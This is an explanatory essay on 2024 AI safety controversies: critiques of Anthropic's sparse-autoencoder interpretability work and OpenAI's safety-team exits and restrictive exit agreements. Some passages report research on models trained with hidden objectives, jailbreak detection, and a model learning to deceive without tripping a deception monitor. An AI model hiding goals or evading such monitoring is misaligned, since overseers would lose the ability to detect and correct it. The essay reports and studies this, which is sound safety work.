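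The researchers wrote that their work does not show that any features are "*actually* useful for safety", only that many plausibly could be. They thought they were probably missing most of Sonnet's features, perhaps by orders of magnitude, and that finding them all with current methods would take more computing power than training Sonnet did. They also had no independent way to check whether the features were the right ones. Their training loss rewarded reconstructing Sonnet's activations accurately while keeping total feature activation low, which is only a stand-in for the understanding people want. The data they used to find the features contained no conversations between users and an assistant, which is how people use Claude.

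AIZI doubted that the method finds the same features consistently. Of 22 safety features the paper lists from the smallest set, he could match only 7 to features listed from the largest. A commenter replied that the lists were probably incomplete, which AIZI accepted was plausible. His count is therefore weak evidence that the other features are missing from the largest set, but anyone relying on a particular safety feature would need to know that the method will find it.

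### The dispute over what the paper had achieved

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, offered the harshest criticism in *EIS XIII* (2024). On 5 May he had published ten predictions about the paper. Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* reproduces them. By his count, the paper did the first three things he listed and none of the others.

| What the paper might do | His odds |
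|---|---|
| Have people check whether the text that activates a feature seems coherent | 99% |
| Steer with features picked because they seem interpretable | 95% |
| Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% |
| Fine-tune a model through its features better than standard methods do | 20% |
| Use the autoencoder to strip out abilities the model did not show in training | 20% |
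| Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% |
| Find and fix one that was not in that data | 5% |
| Detect anomalies, such as jailbreaks, from a high rebuilding error | 15% |
| Train the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% |
| Make arbitrary edits that nobody chose to suit the features | 5% |

Casper gave the paper a score of −0.74 against his predictions and said it had underperformed. The score is less bad than it sounds, because his odds for the last seven predictions add up to exactly one expected success. If the seven were independent, there was about a one in three chance that none would come true. His better argument is that other techniques can also edit and steer models, so without a comparison nobody could tell whether sparse autoencoders were worth the expense.

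The paper did include one rough comparison. In seven cases where steering on a feature worked, the researchers built an alternative direction from the same few examples they would use to find the feature. The alternative worked about as well in two cases and failed in five. They warned that with more examples, other methods might match or outperform theirs.

Casper also accused Anthropic of overselling. He suspected that "safety washing", or making the company look safer than it is, might explain its interpretability research better than practical safety work did. He cited a policy memo in which the venture capital firm a16z claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem. Commenters replied that Anthropic had never said this and that the paper plainly stated its limits, so the fault was a16z's. Casper thought this was mostly fair, but still thought broad claims like "Sparse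 autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" had probably contributed to the misunderstanding.

Mowshowitz thought Casper was holding the paper to an unreasonable standard by asking whether the technique beats its rivals, when Anthropic was asking whether it works at all on a large model and what it can do. He was confident that the safety team was sincere, though he agreed that the paper often presented its work in the most favorable light. He also worried that the examples were hand-picked. A co-author assured him they were not, and pointed to 3,000 random features that Anthropic had published. Those features support the claim that features are generally easier to interpret than neurons, but they don't show that steering generally works, because the steering examples were not random.

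He also worried about how people would use the measurements. In 2024 nobody had trained Sonnet to make its features look good to an observer. If a company started penalising a deception feature during training, the model might learn to deceive without activating that feature, and people who had come to rely on the measurement would miss the deception.

Mowshowitz expected most of Casper's missing results within a year. He set up the Manifold market to test this, asking whether at least eight of the ten would have happened by 26 May 2025 for a model roughly as good as Sonnet. It resolved to "no" on 2 June, after he invited anyone who disagreed to make their case. A "yes" required five of the missing seven, but four would have been "most", so his forecast could still have been right, although the research published that year makes this unlikely.

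### Comparisons with simpler methods

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared sparse autoencoders with other steering methods, as Casper had wanted. They tried to get two small Google models to work a given concept into their answers, using 500 concepts for each layer they tested. A separate model graded whether the answers included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders were "not competitive" at steering or at detecting whether a concept was present.

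This counts against Mowshowitz's guess that steering would be "absolutely super practically useful". He had imagined sliders for qualities such as humour and brevity, but prompting is easier and, in these tests, worked better. The tests used publicly available autoencoders on models much weaker than Sonnet, so Anthropic's features might have performed better.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, focused on detection, using 113 tasks such as recognising front-page headlines. They tested whether an imaginary practitioner choosing among five ordinary methods would do better if probes built on autoencoder features were added to the options. With plenty of clean data, the practitioner did slightly worse. They also found no average gain with scarce data (as few as two examples), lopsided data or wrong labels, where features might have been expected to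 help. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels said their results had become "substantially more negative" since an earlier post.

Google DeepMind published the most direct test of sparse autoencoders for safety in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect users with harmful intentions, including those using jailbreaks the detector had not seen before. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples, while a combination of about 20 fit them but did distinctly worse than the probes on the new jailbreaks. Further training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when given only the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information. The team made research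 on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had over-invested in them.

A more basic doubt is whether the features are the model's own concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data, where the researchers already knew the true features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variance. Artificial data may be a poor guide to real models, but the result means that Anthropic's figure of at least 65% of variance explained is weak evidence that its features were the model's own concepts.

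Casper was therefore right to insist on comparisons. Simpler methods have mostly worked better for detecting or steering towards a concept someone has already chosen. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) argues that the method is better suited to finding concepts nobody knew to look for. The original paper had described this as the main attraction, and Mowshowitz thought it was a big deal. Smith and colleagues also had some success with this when features helped them spot misleading patterns in their own data.

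In 2025 Anthropic published two follow-up papers, linked in Willison (2025), on tracing how features influence one another as a model produces an answer. The Kobe Bryant experiment did not trace those influences. *Auditing hidden objectives*, also from 2025, describes how Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had four teams investigate it without telling them the goal. Three teams found it. They used sparse autoencoders, but also searched the training data and probed the model's behaviour, so the result alone doesn't show how much the autoencoders contributed.

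In later tests, AI agents audited 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. The agents had the most success with tools for questioning a model from the outside. Interpretability tools helped on the easiest models to audit, but not on the harder ones.

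## OpenAI's departures and the agreements that tied earned equity to silence

In the week before Anthropic published its paper, OpenAI lost both leaders of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever left with a warm farewell and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe artificial general intelligence. Jan Leike first posted only the words "I resigned", on 15 May according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. On 17 May he explained that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team the same week.

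Sutskever's exit is weaker evidence about safety than Leike's, because Sutskever had voted to fire Sam Altman in November 2023 and never came back to work after Altman's return (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). But in "OpenAI: Exodus", Mowshowitz counted seven safety researchers who had left within six months, including Sutskever and Leike. By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more departures, including co-founder John Schulman.

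### The missing computing power

When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. About six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to that amount. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and when the team asked for more between reviews, executives routinely refused. Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and nearly all the rest in the fourth.

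Mowshowitz called the promise a lie. It was one only if OpenAI knew in 2023 that it would not keep it, which Kahn's sources did not establish. Stronger evidence came in April 2026 from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarises. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people put the team's share at 1–2% of the company's computing power, and a researcher said most of it was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, who told him the commitment had never been realistic.

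The two percentages may not be directly comparable, since OpenAI promised a share of what it had in July 2023 and the later figure may be a share of a larger total. Murati's remark also doesn't show what Altman believed when the company made the promise. But OpenAI closed the team in the first year, so it cannot have been saving most of the computing power for the fourth.

### Dean Ball's case against separate safety teams

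Dean Ball, a policy writer, suspected that closing the team was healthy. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, he argued that a separate safety team tends to become an internal watchdog. Engineers and managers come to see it as an opponent and discount its warnings. For example, safety staff at NASA raised the problems that later destroyed the shuttles Challenger and Columbia, but others ignored them. A separate team may also focus on enforcing rules and miss larger dangers, which Ball thought had happened before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident.

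He added that safety research is hard to separate from work that makes models more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers began as a safety technique, but it also made ChatGPT useful to the public. Ball wanted to keep some central oversight but spread most of the work across the company.

Mowshowitz called this the most thoughtful version of the argument he had seen, and gave three reasons for rejecting it:

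- The team was doing basic research on a problem that did not exist yet, so it made no sense to put its members into product teams.
- OpenAI was not spreading safety resources around. It was moving them to work on capabilities, after failing to deliver many of them in the first place, and it had lost its two most senior safety researchers.
- Making today's models behave does not count as progress on controlling much more capable ones, because the methods will not carry over.

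Ball had partly conceded the point about basic research. One of his readers added that OpenAI already had a "trust and safety" team, which was much closer to the watchdog he described. His shuttle examples also weaken the case for dissolving a separate safety team. Managers had disregarded warnings, and the Columbia investigators recommended an engineering authority independent of the shuttle programme.

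Mowshowitz's argument about product teams was weaker. According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), OpenAI said it was moving the work into its research teams, and basic research could have continued there. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was also open to the change, but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. The point about resources is harder to answer, because researchers who could not get chips as a team backed by a public promise had little reason to expect more without that promise.

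Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike by emphasising rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. OpenAI also published a ten-point safety update that week, and Mowshowitz noted that it had nothing to do with superalignment or the safety of future models.

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created a "mission alignment" team in September 2024 and later closed it too, moving its seven members elsewhere. Ball joined OpenAI in June 2026 to lead a new team on AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

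### What departing employees had to sign

Leike's explanation was unusual because former OpenAI employees hardly ever criticised the company. Kelsey Piper's first report in Vox, published the same day, explained why. OpenAI's exit agreement combined promises that people often confuse:

- A **non-disclosure agreement** forbids someone to reveal specified information, such as trade secrets.
- A **non-disparagement clause** forbids criticism, even if it reveals no secret.
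- A **release of claims** gives up the right to sue over things that have already happened.

OpenAI used equity to get departing employees to sign its exit agreements. Employees typically receive much of their pay as units in the company, which vest over time. Someone who leaves expects to keep the vested units and lose the unvested ones, which they have not yet earned. Piper compared taking back vested equity to taking back salary.

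The terms worked in sequence:

1. The company's documents required anyone leaving to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release is usually just a waiver of claims, so even a careful new employee might not have worried about it.
2. On leaving, the employee discovered that OpenAI's release also contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause and a ban on revealing the agreement. Acknowledging that it existed was a violation, according to the passage of Piper's report reproduced by Willison.
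3. In two cases Piper reviewed, OpenAI gave people seven days to sign. When one asked for two more weeks, a representative warned that not signing could affect their equity and added that "we're just doing things by the book".
4. One former employee refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him instead that he could not take part in future tender offers.

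Holders of OpenAI units could normally sell them only in a tender offer, an organised sale of a private company's equity. A person barred from every sale still owned the units, so OpenAI could truthfully say it had never taken them away. The founding documents of the company that held the equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell and let it reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero.

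The ban on revealing the agreement protected the arrangement, because former staff could not tell people considering a job at OpenAI what the release contained.

Lawyers disagreed about how unusual OpenAI's exit terms were. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that the threat to vested equity was "egregious and unusual." A lawyer who writes such agreements told Mowshowitz that OpenAI's conduct was mostly standard, that people who receive equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, and that anyone who signs without legal advice has themselves to blame. But the same lawyer thought it unfair to turn a "release of claims" into lifelong silence, and called a seven-day deadline highly unusual, saying 21 days would have been more typical.

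The same lawyer expected that Anthropic used non-disparagement clauses too, and was partly right. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed that the company had routinely put them in severance agreements. He said it was removing the clauses and had never tied them to vested equity.

The agreements may not have been valid. Another lawyer, quoted in "OpenAI: Fallout", pointed out that each side of a contract must give something, and OpenAI seemed to be offering people only what they already owned. That lawyer had seen only press reports, not the documents, and a departing employee with a week to decide could hardly count on winning the argument in court.

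### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign the exit agreement, even though he risked losing his equity, which made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

If he had signed, he would have kept the units but could not have criticised OpenAI or explained why he was silent. Because he refused, he could tell Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", but he still had a duty to keep the company's secrets, such as confidential plans.

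When Kokotajlo refused to sign, he had no assurance that he would keep his units. Mowshowitz wrote that everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. One reader of "OpenAI: Fallout" blamed greed, but another replied that few people would give up millions for the right to complain on Twitter, especially if they thought the form was standard. The second explanation seems fairer and also explains why the arrangement lasted so long.

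### What the executives knew

In his apology of 18 May, Altman wrote that he "did not know this was happening" and that he should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. Kwon took the blame for how long it had lasted.

On 22 May Piper published documents that made both statements harder to believe. Altman had signed the equity company's founding documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Gizmodo concluded that the papers suggested he did know. Kwon had signed a letter telling departing employees they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret non-disclosure agreement.

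A signature proves that someone approved a document and had the chance to read it, but he may not have read every clause or known how the staff handling departures would use it. Altman signed long corporate paperwork, so he may have missed the passages on equity. Kwon's signature is stronger evidence that he knew, because the letter he signed stated the threat in plain language. He may have approved it once as a template, but he could hardly have read it without noticing what it did.

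The dates are also a problem for OpenAI. Piper found the same kind of language in documents Lightcap signed as late as 29 April 2024, probably after the team had, by Kwon's account, "caught" the problem. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also claimed to have noticed the problem in February and begun updating the documents in April, which would mean it kept using the old terms for at least two months.

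Mowshowitz thought it highly implausible that the executives hadn't known about the clause. He argued that lawyers do not put so unusual a clause into a contract without telling their client. The terms had stayed secret for about five years, and might have stayed secret longer without Kokotajlo. This weakens one defence of Altman, that he is too clever to have knowingly used terms that were bound to cause a scandal. When Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

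Todor Markov, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said in a court declaration the following year that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the agreements. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor, and his statement is his judgement of Altman, not a record of a conversation in which Altman discussed the clause.

Altman's honesty became an issue again in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Murati testified that he would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, was one of three witnesses who suggested that OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. Altman testified that he was honest and trustworthy, as Ortutay and O'Brien reported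 in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026).

The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). But the case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle what Altman knew about the exit terms.

Mowshowitz also argued that the board's decision to fire Altman in November 2023 would plausibly have stood if the agreements had not kept former staff from speaking. This is doubtful, because hundreds of current employees brought Altman back by threatening to quit, as Goldman (2024) describes in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*. Those employees had not signed exit agreements. Criticism from former colleagues might have changed some of their minds, but there is no way to know how many.

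### OpenAI's reversal

On 23 May OpenAI also assured former employees that they would keep their vested units, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It said it would not enforce the clauses that barred them from recruiting its staff, and it promised to take non-disparagement out of its standard exit documents. It released former employees from their non-disparagement clauses unless the clause was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Mowshowitz guessed that a few prominent people, perhaps including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had negotiated mutual clauses.

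He welcomed the message but did not think it was enough. As he understood it, the promise was not legally binding without a new contract, and OpenAI had said only that it did not "intend" to enforce the old one. A court might still have held the company to a written promise that people had relied on, but a former employee would have had to take the risk that it would not.

Mowshowitz was more worried that the message contained nothing about tender offers. OpenAI had told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". He pointed out that this did not mean they could sell regardless of what they had signed. OpenAI also claimed a right to buy units back at "fair market value", which it officially put at zero.

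In June 2024 OpenAI announced that former employees could take part in equity sales on the same terms as current ones, CNBC reported. This addressed the most serious gap in the May message, which Mowshowitz had identified a few weeks earlier.

### Proving the absence of a secret agreement

If people cannot admit that they have signed an agreement, others cannot tell from their silence whether they did. In AI #65, Mowshowitz asked people to "like" a post on X to declare that they were under no non-disclosure agreement they had to keep secret. The post had 168 likes when he published the roundup.

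One of the posts he quoted in "OpenAI: Fallout" proposed a more lasting version, in which everyone would keep a page on their website stating that they were not bound by a secret agreement, and would take it down if they signed one. Internet companies use the same trick, called a warrant canary, to hint that they have received a secret government demand. It relies on the idea that the law can forbid someone to speak much more easily than it can force them to lie. Some of his readers adopted the idea and added dates, since an old page is weak evidence. The method only works if many people use it, because otherwise you can't infer anything from a missing page.

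### Later protection for whistleblowers

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter on the "right to warn". They asked AI companies not to use non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after that process had failed. The signatories accused OpenAI of putting growth first and using hardball tactics on departing staff. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes Kokotajlo as saying OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to be first.

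The following month, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for doing so. SEC rules forbid companies to stop people reporting possible securities violations, and Whistleblower Network News explains that a restrictive agreement alone can break those rules. This gave the complaint a firmer legal basis than a general objection to silence would have had. But the rules protect reports of securities violations, so they may not protect someone who reports a dangerous AI system.

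In June 2025 two nonprofit watchdogs gathered much of this history in "The OpenAI Files", which draws on legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts. According to Nolan (2025), the watchdogs called for ethical leadership and public accountability as OpenAI moved towards a more profit-driven structure.

California's SB 1047 would have protected whistleblowers. AI #65 quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that Altman explicitly supported that part of the bill. The governor vetoed SB 1047, but similar protection later became law in SB 53. Since January 2026, developers of the most advanced models have not been allowed to use contracts or retaliation to stop certain employees from reporting violations of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting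 channel.

The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks, and it protects reports to authorities or to people within the company who can act on them. It does not create a general right to criticise a former employer in public. It would probably not protect Kokotajlo's statement that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders or Leike's complaint about computing power.
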